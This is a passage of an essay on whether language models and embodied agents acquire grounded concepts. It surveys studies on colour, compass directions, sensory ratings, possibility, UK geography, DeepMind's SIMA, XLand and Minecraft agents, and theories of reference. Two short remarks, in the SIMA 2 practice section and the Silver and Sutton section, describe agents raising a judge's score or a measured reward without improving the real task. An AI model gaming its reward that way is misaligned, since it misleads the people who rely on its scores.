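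Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment applies the problem to language models. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation, and it handles small talk well. Then a bear chases the remaining person, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

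Bender and Koller's argument can't depend on the bear, though that is the part people remember. The octopus has read only two people's messages, which presumably said nothing about fighting bears. Language models have trained on survival guides, and chatbots in 2026 give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's more basic claim, which Bender and her co-authors repeated in the stochastic parrots paper, is that a learner who receives only the forms of language can't learn what they mean.

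This conclusion depends on the premise that text contains too little information about the world. But what people write depends partly on how things are, so the patterns in text may preserve some of the structure of the things described. A model trained on text might then already have the right structure and need only a few links between that structure and the world. Colour is a good first test of this idea because a text-only model has never seen any.

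### Colour words without colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how three text-only models represent colour words with how people see colours. They modelled human colour vision with a standard colour space that has three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The further apart two colours are in this space, the more different they look. The researchers took the names that 51 people had given to 330 coloured chips, kept the 18 most common, and calculated the average position of each.

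For the models' side, they put each colour word into simple sentences about objects that come in many colours, such as skirts and fans, and recorded the activations. They then measured the similarity of every pair of colours in both ways. For the activations they used a correlation. For human vision they used

similarity = exp(−0.001 × distance²)

which gives 0.90 for colours 10 units apart and 0.08 for colours 50 units apart. Beyond that, extra distance makes little difference, because the colours already look entirely different.

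Finally, they compared the two sets of similarities with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, which means the two orders agreed on about 62% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. When they shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer distinguishable from chance.

So the match is real but loose, and simpler methods detect it too. Counts of which words occur near each colour word scored up to 0.17, and an older method that learns one fixed representation per word scored 0.23. Ordinary text evidently contains some of the structure of colour space.

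Abdou and colleagues also trained a probe to predict each chip's coordinates, apparently with much better results. For BERT, the probe explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled coordinates. But the input for each chip was an average of the activations for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people chose each name. If half of them called a chip blue and half called it green, the probe received the midpoint of the activations for "blue" and "green". It could then place the chip correctly even if the model's representations of the two words were arbitrary. This may be why the simple word counts did nearly as well on this test, at 70 to 72 points.

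The models' representations were closer to human vision for warm colours than for cool ones. Earlier research found that people also communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people talk about are more often warm-coloured and the backgrounds cool. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched less well. A model trained on text therefore learns only as much about colour as people's use of words reveals.

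People blind from birth also learn about colour through language. Abdou and colleagues cite experiments in which blind participants showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. It would be odd to say that these people mean nothing by "red". But they have other senses and live among people who see, so their case doesn't show that text alone is enough.

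### Turning the compass

A loose match between two structures doesn't show that a model could use one to navigate the other. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 and four smaller models could do this. They represented each direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". They represented each colour as three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 0, 0) stood for "red".

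The prompt gave examples of some words in a domain, and the model had to name others. It might be given grids for north and east and have to name the grid for south. For colours, it was given the main colours and various shades of red, and had to name colours such as navy blue.

GPT-3 could have succeeded from memory, because tables of colour names and their codes are common on the web. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds. If you are lost in the woods and someone points east and calls it north, you will conclude that south is to the west. That is false, but it follows correctly from the relation between north and south. In a world rotated by a quarter turn, a 1 on the right of the grid means "north" and a 1 at the bottom means "east". A model that knows how the directions are related can work out that a 1 on the left means "south". Memorised grids or colour codes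 would give the wrong answer.

Doing well in the rotated worlds still wouldn't prove that the model used these relations. It might guess one of the direction words missing from the prompt. So the researchers also made scrambled worlds, with the names assigned to positions at random. North might be at the top, east at the bottom and south on the right. Guessing the missing words works equally well in these worlds, but knowing that south is opposite north no longer helps. A model that relies on memory should therefore succeed only in the true world, and one that guesses should score about the same in all three kinds of world. Only a model that uses the relations should do equally well in the true and rotated worlds and fail in the scrambled ones.

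GPT-3's scores for words it had not seen in the prompt fit the last prediction:

| Words | True world | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a lookup table could hardly explain the rotated colour result, and that GPT-3 had probably learned the structure of colour space. GPT-3's mistakes also support this, because they tended to be reasonable substitutes, such as "maroon" for "dark red".

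The scores are low, though. Random guessing among the six spatial words would be right 16% of the time. Patel and Pavlick also report scores for three attempts, which reach 64% for spatial words in the true world, but three different guesses out of six would include the right word half the time. The scoring was also generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The evidence comes from the gap between the rotated and scrambled worlds, and the four smaller models showed little or no such gap.

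A person also had to supply the examples that connected GPT-3's words to the grids. Given a few, it could connect new words too, much as Harnad's learner uses "horse" and "stripes" to learn "zebra". But the grids and colour codes are text, so a strict sceptic can say that GPT-3 only matched one set of symbols to another.

### Smelling a flower

Text might easily preserve the simple structure of colour and direction, but it is less obvious that it preserves what people know through smell or movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,400 words on many scales, and compared the results with existing ratings from large groups of people. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others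 measured how strongly people experience the thing through sight, smell or another sense, or how much they use a part of the body, such as the hand or foot, when they deal with it.

The models agreed best with people on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with flowers. A person's concept of a flower combines its scent, the feel of its petals and the pleasure it gives with what people say about flowers, while a text-only model has only what people say.

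GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images, were closer to people than the other two models were on scales related to vision. They differ from those models in many other ways, but a general improvement probably would not show up mainly in vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that a system may need only some of the human senses to form human-like concepts, because those senses could cover much of human experience.

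Ratings are an indirect way to examine a concept. Just as Claude could add correctly while misdescribing how it did so, a model might know a lot about handling flowers but give poor ratings for hands. A model can also give good ratings but do poorly on a less direct test. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models and abstract words to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties a word brings to mind. The models' ratings matched people's, but when they listed properties freely, the correlation with people was never above 0.37. Google's Gemma models did contain internal features for sensory, bodily and social properties. So these models had information about how people experience abstract things, but used it less than people do unless a question called for it.

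By contrast, Qiu (2025) reports that models trained only to predict language developed concepts whose structure matched people's judgements and resembled patterns of activity in the brain. This result is compatible with the evidence of a gap if text conveys how concepts are related much better than it conveys what it is like to smell or hold something.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

If text teaches a model about the world, the model should be able to tell what could happen from what people only write about. People write a great deal about unusual events and imaginary worlds, so what they write about often doesn't match what could happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction inside eleven models with up to 13 billion weights. They used sentences describing events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow),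 impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday, which isn't the sort of thing that can chill a drink).

To find a direction for, say, "possible rather than impossible", the researchers ran a model on many pairs of similar sentences, one of each kind. They recorded the activations r at the final full stop and averaged the differences:

v = average of (r for the possible sentence − r for the impossible one)

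Given a new pair, they predicted that the sentence with the larger r · v was the possible one. They compared this with the obvious alternative of picking the sentence to which the model assigned a higher probability as text.

For models with at least two billion weights, the directions did as well as text probability or better, sometimes by a wide margin. They also worked on sentences unlike those used to find them. Lepori and colleagues found the direction for impossibility using violations of physics, such as baking a cake in a freezer, and then tested it on violations of biology, such as being born with wings. Another test used pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". According to Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, the directions could distinguish even improbable events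 from impossible ones about 85% of the time.

Frequency is an unlikely explanation. The sentences used to find the directions came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which estimated that all four kinds are about equally common in text. In the same study, people gave impossible and inconceivable events almost identical likelihood ratings, close to zero, yet could tell them apart, so a single scale of likelihood would not capture the distinction.

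Lepori and colleagues also compared the models with people who had decided whether various events were possible. They used three of the directions to predict what share of people would say yes, and made a second set of predictions from text probability alone. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to … | People who said it was possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from text probability |
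|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers made the predictions with a formula they had fitted to people's answers about other events. The model did not itself estimate that 67% of people would think five days possible. But such a formula could work only if the activations distinguished a road from a cloud in the relevant way.

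Michael Lepori, who led the study, says that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The experiment only partly supports this, because it tested how the models classed events, not why. A model might class chilling a drink with fire as impossible because it has learned to associate fire with heat, without learning any general principle about how heat moves. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing many different violations of physics to find out which constraints the models have learned. They also have only preliminary evidence that changing the activations along these directions changes what a model writes.

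### When coordinates do not help

Models seem to understand directions and distances less well when they have to answer questions about real places. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked eight small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, about 506 wards (small electoral areas) in the UK. The questions were whether one ward was north of another, close to it or next to it. To get credit for consistency, a model also had to answer the opposite question correctly. For example, if it agreed that Prescot is west of Todmorden, it had to deny that Prescot is east of Todmorden.

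The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 72% of three-way multiple-choice questions right, but was right about both a question and its opposite only 49% of the time. The models got about half of the yes-or-no questions right, as they would by guessing. Some of the errors were disagreements about the vague word "close". The researchers counted wards as close if they were less than about 48 kilometres apart, while Llama's answers implied a limit of about 17 kilometres.

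The probe results were much more favourable. For five of the eight models, a probe could identify almost perfectly from the activations which concept a question was about. But the probe may have detected little more than particular words, since a question about direction contains a word like "north" and one about distance contains "close" or "far".

Radouane and colleagues then added each ward's coordinates, the distance and compass bearing between the wards, and the definition of "close" to the prompt. On average, this improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, and yes-or-no answers remained close to guessing. They conclude that the models' concepts are not grounded in numerical meaning.

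These models failed to apply the concepts, but lack of senses is a poor explanation. The text contained everything they needed, and deciding whether 30 kilometres is less than 48 doesn't require sight or movement. The failure is more like that of the models that defined a rhyme scheme and then chose a word that didn't rhyme. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In an earlier round without coordinates, letting Qwen3-8B reason first raised its consistency on yes-or-no questions from 11% to 41% but lowered its multiple-choice scores. The researchers did not try this in the test with coordinates. All eight models are also far weaker than the best ones of 2026.

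### How a model's words might refer

Even a model that knows exactly how directions are related might not be referring to anything when it writes "north". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. This fits some words well. Nobody has seen or touched an interest rate, and people understand the term by knowing how it is connected to loans, savings and inflation. On this view, deciding whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states are related, as the experiments on colours and directions tried to do. Knowing that it trained on text isn't enough to decide the question.

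One set of relations can fit several worlds. In Patel and Pavlick's rotated compass, for example, north, east, south and west keep the same relations to each other after a quarter turn. This is why GPT-3 did equally well in the original and rotated worlds, and why those relations can't determine which way north is. It helps to add relations, such as the sun rising in the east and penguins living mostly in the south, but then something has to connect "sun" and "penguin" to the right things. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they hold that a word can have much of its meaning without reference.

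Another reply is that models inherit reference from the people whose words they learned. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. A language model learned its words from the same community, so perhaps its "elm" refers to elms too. One objection is that Putnam intended to use the word as other people did, and it's unclear whether a model has any such intention. A more serious problem here is that things without concepts can inherit reference too. The word "elm" in a printed book refers to elms, and so would the word in Blockhead's stored conversations. Inheritance might therefore explain how a model's sentences can be about elms, but it wouldn't show that the model has the concept.

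Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a stricter account in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They start from the idea that selection gives things functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped well survived. Similarly, if training preserves an internal state because it carries information about something in the world, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state is about that thing. When people reward a chatbot for true answers, the training depends on facts about the world as well as on how texts usually continue. They think next-token prediction alone may also produce such states in limited areas. In their view, a system doesn't need images or a body, and having them isn't enough, because it could receive pictures without training ever giving its states the right function.

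This account gives researchers something to look for, but it depends on what the training rewarded. People who rate a chatbot's answers often can't check them, and may reward answers that agree with what they have read. In that case, training would have selected for agreement with accepted descriptions.

That is the basis of the sceptics' counter-reply, which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out formally. People can learn about the world from texts or from experience, while a language model has only what people have written. It therefore doesn't solve the grounding problem but gets round it, by using content that people have already grounded. The formal analysis counts a model's answer as successful if

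statements in the model's answer ⊆ statements a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Anything else is a hallucination. By this definition, a model that repeats an error found in all the reliable texts is not hallucinating, although what it writes is false. Floridi and colleagues conclude that one should not attribute any understanding to such systems.

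The counter-reply is right about where a text-only model gets its information, but its conclusion is too strong. Most people know about Julius Caesar only through descriptions, and nobody concludes that they are thinking about books instead of Caesar. Models also do more than reproduce what is common in text. Lepori and colleagues could use the models' activations to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, even though text mentions both about equally often, and GPT-3 could apply direction words to worlds in which the usual descriptions were wrong.

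People who read about Caesar already know from experience what a person and a knife are, so they have the kind of basic stock of symbols that Harnad described. Some concepts seem to need a larger stock than others. GPT-3 could make some use of compass directions after a few examples, whereas the models in Xu and colleagues' study were furthest from people on smell and movement. Experience also lets people correct what they have read. Someone who doubts that snow is white can go and look, but a model with only text is limited to comparing descriptions.

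## DeepMind's agents in simulated 3D worlds: learning words by acting

Since 2017, DeepMind researchers have been training agents that can explore simulated 3D worlds. Each agent controls a body, sees from that body's viewpoint, and receives instructions in words. It earns a reward for following them. An agent that learns "pencil" in this way connects the word to something it can find and pick up, much as Harnad proposed. DeepMind's earlier Atari agent also learned from images and rewards, but it wasn't taught any words.

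*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) reports that an early agent needed thousands of attempts before it showed signs of knowing a word, because it first had to learn to see and move. An agent that already knew two words learned new ones notably faster than an untrained one, and the pace seemed to increase as its vocabulary grew.

### New combinations of familiar words

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can recombine what they know in this way. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent could do this in a simulated room with everyday objects.

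Their agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When the researchers told it to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. It also learned to put some objects on a bed or a tray, and then did this with over 90% accuracy for objects it had previously only lifted. So it had not just memorised whole phrases containing "lift" and "put". But lifting took the same movements whatever the object's shape, which made the verb much easier than it is for a child or a robot.

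The word "not" was harder. The room contained two objects, and "find a not box" meant going to the one that wasn't a box. The researchers trained the agent on negation with some words, then tested it on negation with words it had met only in positive instructions.

| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
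| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent that had practised with six words scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a label for the other objects it had practised with, a heuristic that worked perfectly in training.

The researchers also gave agents the same task in different surroundings. In one version of the putting task, the agent saw a whole 9-by-9 grid from above. In another, it saw only the 5-by-5 area around itself, and in a third it walked through a 3D room. For a task about colours and shapes, such as finding a red ball, they compared an agent that could move with a network of almost the same design that had to choose between two objects from a single still image.

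| Task | What the network saw | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting | Whole grid from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting | Grid centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting | 3D room in first person | 99% | 63% |
| Colour and shape | One still image | 95% | 80% |
| Colour and shape | 3D room, moving around | 100% | 100% |

Most of the 3D room's advantage in the putting task therefore came from centring the view on the agent. In a centred view, a cup one step ahead looks the same wherever the agent stands, whereas in a fixed view from above, the picture changes with the agent's position. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view did not have the same benefit.

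The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence for the value of acting. The moving agent saw each object from many angles in training, and during the test it could walk up for a closer look. Hill and colleagues compare the extra views to the standard technique of adding altered copies of pictures to an image network's training data. A network given recordings of the agent's walks would get the same views without choosing any of them. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the varied images rather than from acting itself.

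### Hearing a name once

These agents needed long training for every word. A young child can often connect a new word with an unfamiliar object after hearing it once, which psychologists call fast-mapping. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to do the same.

In the first phase of each round, the agent explored a room with three objects, and when it looked at one, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". In the second phase, the program moved everything to new places and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earned a reward of 1 for lifting the right object, plus 0.1 for each object it visited in the first phase. The program reassigned the nonsense names every round, so a dax could be a teddy bear in one round and a cup in the next. The agent therefore could not store the answer in its weights and had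 to remember what it had just been told, much as GPT-3 had to learn the scrambling rule from the prompt.

Hill and colleagues designed a memory for this, based on a theory that people store words and images in separate but linked forms. At every step, the agent stores a pair: a vector (a list of numbers) for the words it is receiving and another for what it sees. To look something up, it produces a query vector q and compares it with the word half, k, of every stored pair:

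match = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The match score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The memory returns the image halves of the best-matching pairs, giving more weight to better matches. An instruction to pick up a dax can therefore retrieve the images the agent received with "This is a dax", and the agent can look for something similar.

The researchers compared this memory with three others. They also tried adding a second training goal, reconstruction, in which the agent had to rebuild the current image and words from its own internal state. After a billion training steps, the agents picked the right object at these rates:

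| Memory | Rewards only | Rewards and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a running summary) | 33% | 61% |
| DNC (stores words and images mixed together) | 34% | 64% |
| Transformer (the design behind language models) | 32% | 98% |
| Separate words and images | 33% | 98% |

With rewards alone, no agent did better than the 33% expected from guessing, so none learned to use a new name. The reconstruction goal trains the agent on words with the same kind of loss as next-token prediction, except that the agent has already received the words it must produce. The consequences of its actions taught the agent nothing about new names until it also had to represent what it saw and heard, although the popular view credits such consequences with teaching real concepts.

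Without the small reward for visiting objects, the agent failed unless the researchers instead rewarded it for new experiences, measuring the novelty of words and images separately. With the novelty reward, it looked for names without being directly rewarded for doing so.

The 98% applies to conditions like those in training. The agent was right about 70% of the time with five objects in the room and about 50% with eight, compared with 20% and 13% for guessing. It handled objects it had never seen almost perfectly after training with 20 different ones, but much less well after training with only three. In a second simulated world, where the researchers kept the same settings, it scored 65% on new objects, compared with 50% for guessing, and several of the five training runs never mastered the task.

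One failure bears directly on whether the agent had learned a concept. Hill and colleagues named one member of an unfamiliar category a "dax", then asked for a dax when the room contained a different member. This is like calling an armchair a dax and then asking for a dax in a room with a kitchen chair. The agent was right 55% of the time, so it had learned "dax" more as a name for that one object than as a word for a kind of thing. It scored 88% after training in which the second object was always a different member of the category, so that the reward depended on generalising.

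The agent could also combine a new name with what it already knew. When told to put a newly named object, the "dax", on the bed, it was nearly perfect if it had practised placing newly named objects, and well above chance if it had only practised lifting them. But as with GPT-3's sentence about a "Gigamuru", the task was to attach a new label to something the network could already recognise.

### From one room to thousands of games

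A program can easily check whether an agent has lifted the right object, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the agent has tidied up or answered a question sensibly. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), another DeepMind team therefore recorded pairs of people in a virtual playroom, one setting tasks and the other carrying them out, and trained agents to copy the recordings. A second network learned to tell people's behaviour from the agents', and the agents earned rewards when it classified their behaviour as human.

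Two later DeepMind projects used neither human recordings nor English. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents in XLand, a program that generates worlds and games by combining simple goals, such as holding one object while staying out of another player's sight. The agents trained on about 700,000 games and then played new ones, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag. The only test levels where they earned no reward were ones that people could not solve either. Earning some reward is a weak test, though, since an agent can do it while playing badly.

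AdA, a 2023 successor, had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects turn into a third when they touch. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could learn only by experimenting over several attempts at the same game, and it improved about as quickly as people did. This is closer to acquiring a concept from evidence than learning what "dax" means is. But the new games used the same sorts of objects and relations as the training games, so the test could not show whether AdA would be able to discover a different sort of rule.

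Google DeepMind (2024) then moved to commercial video games with SIMA, an agent that sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It learned over 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. It learned language from scratch, from descriptions and instructions attached to recordings of people playing, so it couldn't follow instructions that used words that weren't in that data.

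### A language model learns to play

SIMA 2 is built on a version of Google's language model Gemini. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes three kinds of further training. Most of the data came from recordings of people playing, with instructions in words. A smaller set added reasoning and dialogue that another Gemini model had written to fit the play. The last kind was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The agent acts by writing text in a fixed format, which software turns into key presses and mouse movements. So in the first two kinds of training, SIMA 2 learned to act much as a language model learns to write, by learning to produce the text in its examples.

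In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The researchers also tested both agents on two games that they had kept out of the gameplay training, ASKA (a Viking survival game) and Minecraft (a game about mining and building with blocks). SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each. Of the 50 kinds of task tested in Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time.

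For comparison, people who had played video games, but never Minecraft or ASKA, succeeded at about 19% of a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a selection of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team think SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent tended to search in the wrong places, and people stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

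Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks, precise movements and combat, and its memory covers only a short stretch of play.

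### Practice without human players

The SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without new human recordings. One Gemini model watched the game and proposed tasks that seemed achievable. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts and repeated the cycle.

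The original agent reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours. It had learned to recognise a rain collector and to put out a campfire.

These scores may overstate the agent's ability, because the same kind of Gemini judge that scored the test also provided the rewards in training. An agent can learn to get higher scores from a judge without getting better at the task. The SIMA Team had adjusted the judge's instructions to match people's preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces the problem. They also ran a test that depended less on the judge, in which they gave the agents instructions in a new game of ASKA and compared how far each got. The agent that had practised got much further than the original SIMA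 2, building a shelter within an hour.

The gains also carried over to new places. SIMA 2 practised in urban worlds made by Genie 3, a program that generates explorable scenes from a description, and then did better at most tasks in natural worlds made by the same program. Genie 4, released in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind thinks such worlds could train agents like SIMA.

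Wu advises specifying which system learned. In this case it was a larger system, made up of SIMA 2, two other Gemini models and a training procedure, which produced a new set of weights that could build a shelter. SIMA 2 did not work out how to build one within a single game, the way AdA had worked out rules.

### Which part comes from text?

SIMA 1 learned from gameplay without Gemini, so its poor results in new games suggest that Gemini supplied much of SIMA 2's ability to generalise. In ASKA, SIMA 2 could find a campfire but SIMA 1 could not, even though SIMA 1 had seen campfires in other games. SIMA 2 also had different training data, so Gemini may not account for all of the improvement.

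Some of SIMA 2's successes are easier to trace to Gemini. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, though its gameplay training was all in English, and it interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. SIMA 2 had evidently connected its gameplay training with concepts that Gemini already had. But Gemini had trained on both text and images, so it could have learned the colour of tomatoes from either.

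The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without any gameplay training. In the games that SIMA 2 had trained on, the small version used in SIMA 2 succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and a larger version at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The team concludes that training on text and images does not teach a model to act in such worlds, and that this requires separate training.

That conclusion is about acting and doesn't settle whether Gemini lacked the concepts. A person who knows what a campfire is may still fail to reach one with an unfamiliar controller. The extra training improved Gemini's ability to act but not its general reasoning. SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test.

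A newer DeepMind experiment used very different controls. In October 2026, the company reported that four agents running on the model Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon, with no human help during the game. The agents received text instead of pictures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. Each agent wrote a short program, for example to walk somewhere and mine the nearby iron, then read a report of its position, health and any errors before writing the next one. They wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and died 605 times.

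So a language model can pursue a goal in a 3D world for more than a day without seeing that world. This is good evidence that text can convey much of what a player needs to know, but Minecraft is a favourable case. Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) notes that the model already knew the game from its training data, that the software gave it information no human player can see, and that it played only one run, on the "Easy" setting. The software also planned routes, so the agents avoided much of what makes SIMA 2's task difficult.

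The agents also had to learn by trial and error, even though they already knew about Minecraft. The dragon kept recovering because ten crystals on tall pillars restored its health. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) describes how, after about 21 hours, one agent found that it could stack blocks of dirt beside a pillar, climb up and break the crystal by hitting it. The team destroyed all ten crystals in the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. Human players have written about this method for years, so the model's training data may well have included descriptions of it, but the agents still needed hours of failure before using it.

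Dreamer, an earlier DeepMind system, learned Minecraft without human data. Shibu (2025), in *Google’s AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, reports that it played for nine days, and the researchers started a new world every half hour, until it could find a diamond within 30 minutes. To find one, a player has to cut wood, make tools and dig deep underground. Dreamer used its experience to build a world model of the game. It learned by playing what the Gemini agents could have read in a guide, but nobody could ask it in words to do a different task.

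### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want many more AI systems to learn as Dreamer did. In a 2025 essay, they predict an "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's summary in *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the supply of human data. These agents would keep learning for months or years instead of stopping when training ends.

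Silver left DeepMind to pursue this and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established product. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, writes that the company intends to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Investors' confidence is not evidence that these methods will work outside games.

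AlphaZero remains the best evidence for Silver's side. A system that learned only to predict human games would probably not have developed the unusual plans that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero.

But most human activities, unlike chess, have no built-in reward. When SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, Gemini chose the tasks and judged the results, so even this "self-generated" experience depended on a model trained on human data. If Gemini had been wrong about what counts as a shelter, SIMA 2 would have learned the mistake. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurable results in the world, such as exam marks or carbon dioxide levels. Somebody still has to decide which measurements matter, and an agent may find ways to improve a measurement without improving what it was meant to measure.

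The opposing view is that text already contains much of what experience teaches, because people write down what they learn. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think that language models can still go a long way. The Minecraft run supports their view, as does GPT-3's use of compass directions even though it could not move around.

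ASKA is a better test than Minecraft of how much text leaves out, because it came out only in June 2024 and people have written far less about it. What SIMA 2 had learned from text, images and other games was enough for fewer than a quarter of the fixed tasks in ASKA, and it learned to do the rest through practice. But practice worked only because the agent could already understand the instructions and succeed some of the time. Hill and colleagues' agents, which started with no language, needed a billion steps to learn to fetch objects in one room.

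### Being able to check

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who has also worked at DeepMind, gives another reason contact with the world might matter. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he considers a model that completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi". He thinks this shows that the model can predict which word is likely to come next, which is different from believing something about Burundi. He argues that a system with beliefs about the world must be able to revise them using evidence from the world, and a model that only continues text receives none. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" fits better as a system gains ways to perceive and act.

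SIMA 2 comes closer to meeting this condition. While looking for a campfire in ASKA, it wrote, "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out." It walked over and correctly reported that it had found one. A more informative test would place something in the distance that only looks like a campfire and check whether SIMA 2 withdraws its guess and keeps searching.

The Minecraft agents arguably meet the condition better, although they had no visual input. When a program failed, they read the error, changed their approach and recorded the lesson in shared notes. Shanahan's argument requires evidence that can prove the system wrong, and text can supply that if it reports what has just happened. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that runs code or looks things up has some claim to beliefs, at least about the things it can check.

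An agent can be open to correction and still lack a concept. The Breakout agent constantly revised its estimates during training, yet it missed the ball when the paddle and ball changed colour.

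## Unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems: working out a new concept

The agents that finished Minecraft ran on a model whose training data included information about the game. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small computer games, and kept 110 of them private, to test whether a system can work out rules that nobody has published. The games make up ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two, a player saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid into the other, and applied it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, gives no such examples, so the player has to produce the evidence by trying things. Wu treats this as a separate ability from learning a rule from examples chosen by someone else.

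### Games without instructions

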